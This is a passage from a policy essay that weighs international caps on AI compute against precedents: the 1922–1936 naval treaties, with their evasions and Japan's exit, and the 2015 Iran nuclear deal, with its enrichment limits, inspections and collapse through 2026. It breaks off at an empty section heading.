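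That answers the worry about who would need a license, but it does less for people whose work runs on someone else's chips. A critic of Plan A points out in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan's monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to what passes through the licensed data centers, in a future where most of the economy runs on AI. On at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, the plan would guarantee that operators keep no record of users' conversations, while up to 100 billion would run without that guarantee. One of the planners replied that Plan A would still work if the guarantee covered a much larger share, and that the alternatives would concentrate power more.

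### Where the two sides part

Seven questions divide the advocates from the critics:

1. Did the naval treaties restrain the arms race, or did they redirect it into ships and weapons outside the limits? R Street's warning depends on the members having lost more than they gained.
2. Can inspectors police a cap on a dual-use technology? The bioweapons convention had no inspectors, so Iran's uranium enrichment is a better test.
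3. Do limits survive members who cheat and outsiders who never join? Oil, tin and coffee producers have decades of experience with both, which neither side has used much.
4. Can governments count the world's AI chips and find the hidden ones? Export controls depend on this as well as treaties.
5. Can inspectors separate dangerous computing from ordinary computing without reading everyone's work?
6. Could Washington and Beijing agree on shares? The argument of *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that terms letting China catch up would repel Washington, while terms preserving a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.
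7. Would there be time to answer a breach? Japan left openly and Germany's violations were no secret, so in both cases the trouble lay in the response.

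## Did the naval treaties restrain the arms race or redirect it?

The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 are the closest precedent for a cap on compute, because rival great powers agreed to limit the weapon their admirals valued most. R Street argues that the treaties only reorganized the competition, to the advantage of the member willing to leave. That claim depends on how much building the limits prevented, how much they shifted to other kinds of ship, and whether Japan gained by leaving.

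### The race of 1921

After the First World War, the United States, Japan and Britain were heading for a race to build capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but more lightly armored battle cruisers. The United States was building a fleet that Congress had approved in 1916. Japan planned eight new battleships and eight new battle cruisers, and the British government, short of money, had reluctantly decided to keep pace (John Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer 1994, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*). The British Admiralty projected that by 1928 Britain would finish 13 capital ships of the latest type, while Japan would finish its 16 and the United States would have 24.

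Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing that the navies immediately stop building capital ships, start no new ones for ten years, and scrap their unfinished ones and many older ones. Most informed people had expected a treaty that let the American program go ahead.

Hughes took the ships already in service as his baseline, which rewarded countries that finished ships quickly. Japan hurried to complete the battleship Mutsu and refused to give it up. In return, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain won the right to build two. Hughes had meant each of the three navies to keep one battleship of the newest type, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history site, but they ended up with eight between them. A government that expected a freeze on AI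 chips would have a similar reason to fill its data centers before the freeze began.

Maurer thinks the conference came just in time. He estimates that after another year's work, seven more American ships would probably have been over half finished, and politicians might no longer have been willing to scrap them.

### The terms of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Its text is in the State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The Navy historians Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, give 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. Those were the American and Japanese figures in Hughes's opening offer.

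No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start building a capital ship until November 1931, and after that only to replace one reaching 20 years of age. The tonnage totals applied to these replacements. In the meantime, each navy kept the ships the treaty named, so Britain began with 580,450 tons and would come down to its total as old ships retired.

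The drafters also defined scrapping. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, the owner of a condemned ship had to remove or destroy its guns, ammunition and aiming instruments, along with either its side armor or its engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target.

Japan's planners had calculated that they needed 70 percent of an opponent's strength to win in their home waters, and the treaty gave them 60. Japan accepted because the United States and Britain agreed not to build or strengthen bases in most of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. The ban did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. American and British fleets would therefore have no strong base near Japan at the start of a war, and Maurer judges that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Katō Tomosaburō,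 who led the Japanese delegation, also recognized that accepting a limit on Japan's fleet would shrink the American fleet that threatened it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

The treaty would run until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice. One member's notice would end it for all five.

### What counted as a ton

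A ship's weight depends on how much fuel, water and ammunition it carries, so the negotiators needed a rule about what to count. The Americans objected to counting fuel because their ships had to cross the Pacific, while Italy's could stay in the Mediterranean. A limit that included fuel would have left an American ship with less weight for guns and armor. The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition, food and drinking water aboard but without fuel or reserve feed water, the spare water for its boilers. Naval Gazing points out that no ship ever sailed in that condition.

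Designers soon exploited the definition. Some warships had liquid-filled compartments along the hull to absorb torpedo blasts. According to Naval Gazing's author, navies could avoid counting the liquid by leaving the compartments dry most of the time. A reader of the site adds that the US Navy reclassified half the ammunition storage in one class of cruisers as emergency reserves. Both were writing in a comment thread and cited no documents.

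The best-known evasion involved the American aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga. The treaty let each navy convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but American designers could not make a good carrier at that weight. Another clause let navies add 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines. The US Navy decided that this clause also covered its conversions, and for almost their whole careers it listed the two ships at 33,000 tons although they displaced 36,000.

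Designers can add capacity through any feature that a legal limit does not measure, and chip companies have since designed products to fit export limits in much the same way.

### The cruiser race

Hughes had also wanted totals for smaller warships. Britain refused the proposed limit on cruisers, the medium-sized ships that patrolled its trade routes, because it believed it needed 70 of them. Britain wanted to ban submarines, but France opposed the ban. The delegates gave up on totals for both cruisers and submarines. They limited warships other than capital ships and carriers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but let every navy build as many as it liked. They based these limits on an existing British class.

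The Washington Treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the total number, and navies soon adopted the maximum size as their standard design, known as the "treaty cruiser". Japan and France, which had smaller shares of battleships, built cruisers and submarines to compensate. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP has the same gap, since it limits the size of each training run but not the total across all runs. MIRI tries to close the gap with its rules on post-training and algorithm research.

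In 1927 the naval powers tried to fix the problem at a conference in Geneva. France and Italy refused to take part. Britain had accepted a battle fleet no larger than the American one, but it would not accept equality in cruisers because it had an empire to defend. Japan tried to work out a compromise, but the conference ended without an agreement.

The London conference of 1930 succeeded mainly because nobody wanted to repeat the failure at Geneva and the Depression had strained every government's budget, according to a later Naval Gazing article (2019). Political leaders also overruled their admirals. President Herbert Hoover and Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald settled the cruiser dispute themselves, and the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, overrode the objections of the navy's general staff.

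The negotiators got past the question of equal shares by dividing cruisers into two types. The United States received more tonnage in heavy cruisers, with guns above 6.1 inches, and Britain more in light ones. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* also covers destroyers, the smaller escorts, and submarines. With the 1922 limits added, the three largest navies had these allowances, in tons of standard displacement:

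| Type of ship | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
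| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Across the four warship types added to the limits in 1930, Japan was allowed 69.8 percent of the American total, almost exactly what its planners wanted, but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Washington and Beijing could try a similar trade, accepting a lower limit on one kind of compute for a higher limit on another.

The London treaty also capped the number of heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. The three navies gave up nine more capital ships, though each could keep one, partly disarmed, for training, and they extended the building holiday to the end of 1936. Because France and Italy stayed out of the new totals, the other three agreed that if a country outside the totals built enough to threaten one of them, that country could raise its own limits and the other two could raise theirs in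 proportion.

Each new rule led to another round of design. The 1922 treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count toward the total. Japan laid down a small carrier, the Ryūjō, in 1929. The London treaty closed the gap a year later by counting carriers of every size. Japan had to modify the Ryūjō several times because it was unstable.

### Overweight ships

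None of the naval treaties provided for inspection. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study prepared for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, found no sign that the negotiators had considered it. The parties sent one another each new ship's dimensions and weight, and apparently relied on the naval attachés at their embassies to notice anything wrong.

An outsider can estimate a ship's weight from its length, width and draft (how deep it sits in the water). Naval Gazing estimates that a navy reporting a false draft could hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent before the cheating became obvious.

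Japan went nearly that far. Its Myōkō-class heavy cruisers were designed right at the limit, but the naval staff then added torpedo tubes and other equipment that it calculated would put the ships about 500 metric tons over, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The first ship finished was almost 1,000 tons heavier still. Later, after the London treaty had capped heavy cruisers, Japan gave its four Mogami-class cruisers smaller guns so that they would count as light ones. Wikipedia's *Mogami-class cruiser* gives their reported weight as 8,500 tons and their true weight as about 11,000. Across the four ships, the hidden 10,000 tons equaled a tenth of Japan's allowance for light cruisers.

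Italy cheated too, and Britain found out by chance. In August 1936 an explosion of aviation fuel damaged the Italian cruiser Gorizia off Spain, and the ship put into the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. Dockyard workers could easily tell that it was far over its declared weight and reported this to their superiors. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised it with Italy, according to the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island.

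As late as 1968, the study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the signatories appeared to have honored the naval treaties. It also described how American officers in the late 1920s and 1930s believed that Japan was secretly fortifying its Pacific islands, where it allowed no naval observers. Japanese records later did not support this suspicion, but it helped convince Americans that Japan would not keep any treaty. There were no inspectors to correct the mistaken suspicion or to catch the violation Japan did commit.

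The countries known to have cheated did so by adding weight to ships that everyone could see, and none hid a whole battleship. The treaties' limits on total tonnage could therefore work without inspectors. AI chips fit in a suitcase, so governments could not rely on embassy staff to count them.

### Japan leaves

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and the conflict in China and the Depression strengthened the radicals at home. The agreements on China and the Pacific that accompanied the 1922 treaty were breaking down, and many Japanese had come to see the 60 percent ratio as a mark of Western, and even racial, superiority.

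In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the 1922 treaty. At a second London conference, which opened a year later, it demanded equality before it would discuss anything else, and walked out when Britain and the United States refused. The 1922 treaty and the London limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines all ended on December 31, 1936.

The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in March 1936, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which did not limit total tonnage. The parties kept the 35,000-ton limit on each capital ship, agreed to build no more heavy cruisers before 1943, and promised to send one another the details of each new ship at least four months before starting to build it. They also lowered the gun limit to 14 inches, on condition that all the 1922 signatories accepted it by April 1937, but Japan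 did not accept it and the limit returned to 16 inches.

The treaty also had an escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty built or even authorized a ship over the limits, any member could announce that it meant to exceed them too. The members would consult, and after three months each could build what it thought its security required. In 1938 the three raised the limit on capital ships to 45,000 tons. Italy joined that December, and Britain told Rome that it did not intend to go beyond 40,000 tons unless another European country did, according to the Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938). The clause let members respond to outsiders without abandoning the treaty, but it could not speed up construction. Another article of the treaty states that nothing in it should serve as a precedent for any future treaty.

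Britain had made a separate agreement with Germany in June 1935. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) gives the terms. The German fleet was limited to 35 percent of the combined fleets of Britain and its dominions. For submarines the limit was 45 percent, which Germany could raise to equality after giving notice and discussing it. Both governments called the arrangement permanent. The Admiralty wanted to avoid a race in numbers and to learn what Germany was building.

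Germany gave up very little in the 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which capped its fleet at 35 percent of British tonnage. Its shipyards would have needed many years to reach that level, according to a study by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Britain also consented to a German navy far larger than the Treaty of Versailles allowed. In April 1939, with its fleet still well below the limit, the German government renounced the agreement and blamed a British policy of encirclement. A ceiling far above a country's current level does not constrain it until it gets close, and it can withdraw before then. The same could be true of a compute ceiling that China accepted while it had far fewer chips than the ceiling allowed.

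### What the navies scrapped and what they built

The 1922 treaty required navies to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of capital ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a presentation by a group of wargame designers. Navies then competed mainly in heavy cruisers and aircraft carriers. The three largest navies' allowances for those two types total about 786,000 tons, so even if they had used their full allowances, the new ships would have weighed less than half as much as the ones scrapped.

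This somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because Britain could not afford to keep all its old battleships in service and would have retired some of them anyway. Navies also competed in light cruisers and submarines, but the allowances for these included ships left over from the war and so do not show how much was new.

The ships that were never built are a better measure of the treaties' effect. The Admiralty's projections add up to 53 modern capital ships across the three navies by 1928, whereas the treaty left them with eight of the newest type. The Admiralty may have counted some slightly older American ships as modern, and legislatures might not have paid for every ship, but the gap is still large. Maurer judges that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been. In tonnage and cost, then, the treaties mostly restrained the competition.

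The naval treaties redirected innovation more than spending. In 1922 the navies had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had used little of their carrier allowances, and Somogyi and Blanton conclude that this played a significant part in encouraging carrier construction. The United States converted unfinished hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap under the treaty into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan did the same with the Akagi and Kaga. In the Second World War, the carrier replaced the battleship as the most important warship. Navies would probably have developed carriers anyway, since several were already experimenting with them, but the treaty gave admirals a reason to take them seriously sooner.

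Cruisers were a weaker substitute for battleships, so the shift to them did little harm to the treaty's purpose. Carriers were a stronger substitute, though nobody at Washington could have been sure of that in 1922. A cap on compute could likewise push developers toward a stronger substitute, if better algorithms turned out to matter more than extra chips.

### The historians' disagreement

Historians and strategists have drawn very different lessons from these treaties. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, the historian Ernest May describes how opinion shifted with events. Commentators admired Hughes's boldness in the 1920s, but in the 1930s they saw the conference as a lesson in wishful thinking. In the early Cold War, skeptics cited it as proof that arms control needs strict enforcement.

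Maurer's chapter sets out the main criticisms. Corelli Barnett, a British historian, called the conference one of the major catastrophes of English history because Britain gave up its alliance with Japan and its chance to build warships. Bruce Berkowitz, who writes on arms control, thinks the treaty may have been irrelevant, since voters in all these countries would have refused to pay for a battleship race. He also compares the limits to price controls, which hold down some prices without removing the cause of inflation. Colin Gray, a strategist, thinks the case shows that arms control works only when nobody needs it.

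Several works defend the treaties. Hall's *Britain, America and Arms Control, 1921-37* credits them with controlling competition in the strategic weapons of the day and easing the transfer of Western leadership from Britain to the United States. Hoffman, a Marine officer, argues in *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) that they largely benefited the United States, contrary to the prevailing view among American naval leaders. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) draws on the work of the naval historian John Jordan to reach a similar view, and adds that preventing the Second World War is a lot to expect of a naval agreement.

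Much of the dispute depends on what would have happened without a treaty. Maurer answers Berkowitz with evidence that the three governments expected to build. Lloyd George, the British prime minister, said he would pawn his shirt before letting the United States dominate the seas, and President Warren Harding told a journalist that if the others refused his offer, the United States would join the race in earnest. Harding may have been bluffing, and the United States later spent much of the period below the limits it had negotiated, which supports Berkowitz. But Japan and the United States already had battleships under construction in 1921, and governments find it hard to abandon a half-built ship. Some of the race would probably have happened without a treaty, though perhaps not all 53 ships would have been built.

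Historians also disagree about whether limits can last without a wider settlement. In *Sunken Treaties*, Goldman distinguishes arms control that is part of resolving a political conflict from arms control that deals only with the weapons. The 1922 treaty was the first kind, but by 1936 little remained except technical rules. Maurer similarly concludes that arms control cannot be separated from politics. An agreement on compute that didn't address the rivalry over Taiwan would resemble the 1936 arrangement more than the 1922 treaty.

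### Did the treaties favor the defector?

R Street is right that Japan benefited from the treaties, but most of the benefit came while it was a member. Japan's economy was 18 percent the size of the American one, according to Naval Gazing, yet the treaty allowed it 60 percent of the American tonnage in capital ships. It could not have kept up that ratio in an open race. The freeze on bases also hurt its rivals far more than it hurt Japan. When Japan left, it gave up a limit on a much richer country, and in the 1940s the United States outbuilt it overwhelmingly. The secret extra weight of Japan's cruisers gave it an advantage, but a small one compared with that difference in industry.

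The limits were not the only cause of American weakness in the Pacific, because the United States chose not to build many of the ships the treaty allowed. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study, given this reluctance to build, the gap between the two navies might have been even wider if Japan had been free to build without limits.

R Street's case is stronger for the years after 1934. Maurer defends the 1922 agreement, but he thinks Britain and the United States made a serious strategic mistake in the 1930s by trying to preserve the system instead of treating its collapse as a signal to rearm. Popular support for disarmament had become so strong in the United States that its negotiators could not credibly threaten to build in 1935 and 1936. British industry had also lost capacity. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had warned in 1921 that a long building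 holiday would ruin the yards that built battleships, and according to Naval Gazing, the holiday did them terrible damage.

The members therefore lost time, even though Japan had given them two years' notice that it was leaving. The Roosevelt administration did not begin a major shipbuilding program in 1937, and Japan's build-up went unanswered at first. That year Japan laid down the first of two large carriers designed without treaty limits. Congress authorized another carrier, the Hornet, in 1938.

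## Can a cap on a dual-use technology be policed? Uranium enrichment

Centrifuges are harder to limit than the battleships capped between the world wars, which had no civilian use. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. In 2015 Iran accepted caps on its enrichment and admitted inspectors with unusually wide powers, in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement is the fullest test so far of whether outsiders can police a cap on dual-use equipment. It operated in full for little more than two years, and in 2025 the United States bombed plants it had covered.

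### Measuring enrichment

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, and bombs use about 90 percent. To raise the proportion, a plant turns uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and spins it in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift toward the wall. One centrifuge changes the mixture only slightly, so engineers link many centrifuges in groups called cascades. Each cascade yields a stream of enriched uranium and a stream of waste, known as tails.

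Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The calculation starts from a value function, where x is the fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. Physicists chose this formula because it makes the work a centrifuge does in a year almost independent of the mixture inside it, so a single number can describe a plant's capacity. If a plant feeds in F kilograms of uranium at fraction f, and gets P kilograms of product at fraction p and W kilograms of waste at fraction w, the work is

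SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

The uranium-235 that goes in must equal what comes out, so F = P × (p − w) / (f − w), and W = F − P.

Making 25 kg of 90 percent uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 5,460 kg of natural uranium if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. The product, waste and feed terms come to 44 + 31,345 − 26,566, or about 4,800 SWU. Starting from uranium already enriched to 3.67 percent takes only about 665 kg of feed and 1,700 SWU. Almost two thirds of the enrichment work is done by 3.67 percent because the plant has by then discarded 88 percent of the original material, nearly all of it uranium-238.

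The same formula gives the other rows below. The last column assumes 5,060 IR-1s, Iran's oldest centrifuge model, each producing 1 SWU a year, and does not include the time needed to rearrange them.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work to reach 25 kg at 90% | Time for 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 5,460 kg | 4,820 SWU | 11 months |
| 3.67% | 665 kg | 1,725 SWU | 4 months |
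| 20% | 114 kg | 460 SWU | 1 month |
| 60% | 38 kg | 115 SWU | 8 days |

The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* rates each machine at one SWU a year. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, put the actual output at 0.75 to 1 SWU. He estimated that 9,000 machines would need six to seven months to enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb, which agrees with the formula.

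A government can also enrich uranium faster by using more of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* explains that a plant can push material through faster and leave more uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste contains 1 percent uranium-235 instead of 0.3 percent, a plant starting with uranium enriched to 3.67 percent needs a quarter more feed but a third less work, about 1,160 SWU in total. Only a state with a large stock of enriched feed can do this.

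### Why the deal capped three things

In July 2015, Iran and the E3/EU+3 (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the European Union) concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) in Vienna. Before the deal, according to the Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2024), Iran had about 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m at its main enrichment plant at Natanz, and 2,700 IR-1s at Fordow, inside a mountain. For ten years, the deal allowed Iran to enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1s, all at Natanz. For fifteen years, Iran could not enrich uranium beyond 3.67 percent or hold more than 300 kg of UF6 at that level. Another 1,044 IR-1s stayed at Fordow, where Iran agreed not to enrich uranium.

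One cap would not have been enough. A 300 kg stock of UF6 contains only about 203 kg of uranium, less than a third of the 665 kg needed for a bomb. Iran could get about 7.6 kg of weapons-grade uranium from it and would have to make the other 17.4 kg from natural uranium. Making all 25 kg would take about 3,900 SWU, or nine to twelve months' work for 5,060 IR-1s. The IAEA's benchmark is 25 kg of uranium-235, or nearly 28 kg of 90 percent material, which would take ten to fourteen months.

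Dropping any one of the three limits shortens this drastically:

- With no limit on the stock, Iran could have saved up 665 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent and finished in four to five and a half months.
- If Iran could have held its 300 kg of UF6 at 20 percent, it would have had more than enough feed and needed little over a month.
- With all its earlier centrifuges running, the small stock would have held it up for only about two months.

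The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives the official result of the deal as a breakout time of at least one year for at least ten years. Before the deal, Iran could have broken out in a few months with its stockpile and centrifuges.

Breakout time covers only the time needed to enrich the uranium. In 2015 American intelligence thought Iran would also need about a year to build the rest of a bomb, though it could do that work while enriching. According to the Congressional Research Service, negotiators used breakout time as an unclassified stand-in for Iran's whole ability to make nuclear weapons, and a State Department official called it a useful way to quantify American goals. It let the parties translate a general concern into limits on centrifuges and kilograms of uranium.

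The limit on centrifuge numbers also had to account for better machines. An IR-2m does 3 to 5 SWU a year, so the 1,000 at Natanz could do about as much enrichment as the entire permitted plant. The deal therefore named the IR-1 as the permitted machine and sent the IR-2ms to storage. Similarly, a compute cap that counted chips without converting them into H100-equivalents would let a country add capacity by switching to better chips.

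The negotiators also tried to stop Iran from switching to other ways of making bomb material. For ten years Iran could separate uranium only with gas centrifuges, which ruled out lasers and other methods. It could test small numbers of advanced centrifuges, but for the two newest designs it had to mix the enriched and waste streams back together so that no product accumulated. A bomb can also use plutonium, which forms in reactors, so Iran agreed to fill the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete and to extract no plutonium from spent fuel for fifteen years. The naval powers had left cruisers almost unrestricted in 1922, whereas the Iran agreement limited the alternatives from the start. Like the naval powers in 1936, the parties declared that their agreement set no precedent for others.

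### What the cap cost Iran

Limits on enrichment are hard to draft because fueling a power reactor takes far more enrichment work than making a bomb. A 1,000-megawatt reactor such as Iran's at Bushehr uses a little over 20 tons of low-enriched uranium a year. By the formula above, producing that much takes roughly 100,000 SWU, about twenty times the work for one bomb. A plant that can fuel one such reactor could therefore make material for some twenty bombs a year.

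No limit could have given Iran both a civilian fuel industry and a long breakout time. The 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges it was permitted could supply only about a twentieth of the Bushehr reactor's needs. Iran could accept this because Russia supplies Bushehr's fuel, and the stockpile limit did not count Russian fuel assemblies, which are hard to turn back into gas.

Companies likewise use far more AI chips to serve customers than they would need for a training run at MIRI's proposed ceiling. Iran let Russia supply its fuel, but neither China nor the United States could easily rely on the other for computing.

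### How inspectors checked

Iran had built both Natanz and Fordow in secret, so inspectors had to rule out a third plant, which was harder than counting centrifuges at Natanz. They monitored the whole supply chain, so that anyone running a hidden plant would have had to hide every step of that chain.

The IAEA could monitor uranium from the mills for 25 years to check that all of it went to the declared conversion plant at Isfahan, so a secret enrichment plant would also need a secret source of ore.

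For 20 years inspectors could also track the centrifuges' key parts: rotor tubes (the spinning cylinders) and bellows (the thin, flexible joints that hold long rotors together). Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, and inspectors could count and number them. Iran also had to declare the machine tools that made these parts and let the agency monitor the tools continuously.

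Iran stored its spare centrifuges in a hall at Natanz under seals and cameras. It could replace a broken IR-1 centrifuge with a stored one only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*, this check stopped Iran from reporting working machines as broken and moving them to a secret plant. Iran could make new IR-1s only if the spare stock fell to 500, and then no faster than machines were failing.

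Inspectors could ask for access to the working plant every day, and Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors and issue them long-term visas. Electronic seals transmitted their status to the inspectors. Instruments on the pipes measured the enrichment level as the gas flowed past, whereas inspectors had previously relied on samples sent to a laboratory. Such an instrument can check a limit on use without revealing much else about the plant, but data centers do not have an equally simple meter.

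Iran could also have tried to buy equipment it could not make. For ten years, anyone who wanted to sell it listed nuclear or dual-use equipment had to apply through a UN Security Council procurement channel, where the parties to the deal reviewed each sale. Unapproved equipment found in Iran would be evidence of a breach, even if inspectors never learned its purpose.

The parties agreed on a timetable for inspecting places Iran had never declared. The IAEA would first explain its suspicions and ask for clarification. If the answers did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and Iran had 14 days to agree on terms or offer another way of settling the agency's concerns. After that, a commission of the parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Five of the commission's eight votes were enough for a decision, so the United States, the three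 European states and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

Critics at the time wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere" instead of a process that could take 24 days. How much the delay mattered depended on what Iran might be hiding. Uranium leaves particles that are difficult to scrub from a building, and a plant full of centrifuges is hard to move in three weeks, but a small team modeling a warhead on computers can pack up in an afternoon. The Belfer Center judged that the deal gave a good chance of catching a secret enrichment plant but a much lower chance of catching weapons research or work on better centrifuges, because these need few people and little equipment. Violations of MIRI's proposed ban on some algorithm research would be similarly hard to detect.

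The parties also planned for a breach. A government with a complaint had to spend up to 35 days trying to settle it, and could then go to the Security Council. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief from sanctions. If no resolution passed, the old UN sanctions returned. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and neither Russia nor China could block their return. With the 24 days allowed for access to a suspicious site, the process would take about three months, well under the one-year breakout time. But sanctions would not stop centrifuges, so if a state were determined to finish a bomb, the others would still have had to choose between accepting it and using force.

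### From compliance to collapse

The caps took effect in January 2016. Twice that year Iran slightly exceeded the deal's 130-ton limit on heavy water, a coolant for some reactors, and each time it corrected the excess. The IAEA found no breach of the enrichment caps. In May 2018 President Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions. The deal required no notice before leaving, whereas the 1922 naval treaty required two years.

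Iran waited about a year before responding to the US withdrawal. The 2015 nuclear deal recorded Iran's position that new sanctions would be grounds to stop carrying out its commitments "in whole or in part", and Iran did this in announced steps. In July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran had exceeded the limits on its enriched uranium stock and its enrichment level. That autumn Iran began enriching with advanced centrifuges and resumed enrichment at Fordow. It reached 20 percent enrichment in January 2021 and 60 percent that April.

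The breakout time shrank accordingly. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* estimated it at 3.8 months as of late February 2020. A State Department official put it at as little as one week in March 2022, and the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

Much of the change came from better machines. By February 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report*, Iran had almost 16,900 enriching centrifuges, a little over three times the deal's limit of 5,060 IR-1s. They could do about 43,800 SWU a year, nearly nine times what the permitted IR-1s could do at their full rating.

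In February 2021 Iran stopped letting the IAEA carry out the deal's extra monitoring. Inspectors kept their ordinary access to declared nuclear material under Iran's Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards agreement, but they could no longer monitor centrifuge manufacturing. That access still allowed the IAEA to calculate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent just before the June 2025 attacks. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, estimates that this stock took about 55,330 SWU to produce. Enriching all of it to 90 percent, enough for nine bombs, would take only 564 more if Iran saved time by leaving a lot of uranium-235 in the waste. One cascade of 175 advanced IR-6 centrifuges could produce a bomb's worth every 25 days, and Goldston thinks it credible that Iran had already hidden such a cascade.

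In June 2025, after the IAEA had declared Iran in violation of its nonproliferation obligations, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, and that inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began.

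Britain, France and Germany then used the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, shortly before it was due to expire. The old Security Council resolutions came back into force in late September 2025, over the objections of Iran, Russia and China. The United States had tried to use the procedure in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the nuclear deal. The restored resolutions demand that Iran suspend all enrichment, so on paper the limit fell from 3.67 percent to zero while inspectors could not visit the plants.

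### The position in late 2026

Inspectors regained some access in 2025. The IAEA (2025) reported in November that they had visited many of the facilities the attacks had missed. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a larger offensive, and all field inspections stopped. They resumed in June, but only at the Bushehr power station, according to the IAEA (2026).

On June 17, Trump signed an initial agreement under which Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, while the United States waived sanctions and let Iran sell its oil freely (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). More attacks followed before the two sides agreed to halt them, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. They were still talking in November (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026).

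Inspectors still had not seen the bombed sites. In a confidential report of November 13, the IAEA told its members that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the 2025 strikes targeted. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors visited only Bushehr in the latest quarter, and that the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for after a year and a half. The IAEA thinks the uranium is still in Iran, and Iran's foreign minister says it lies under rubble. American and Iranian officials both say Iran has not resumed enrichment, but inspectors cannot confirm this.

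### Did the inspections fail?

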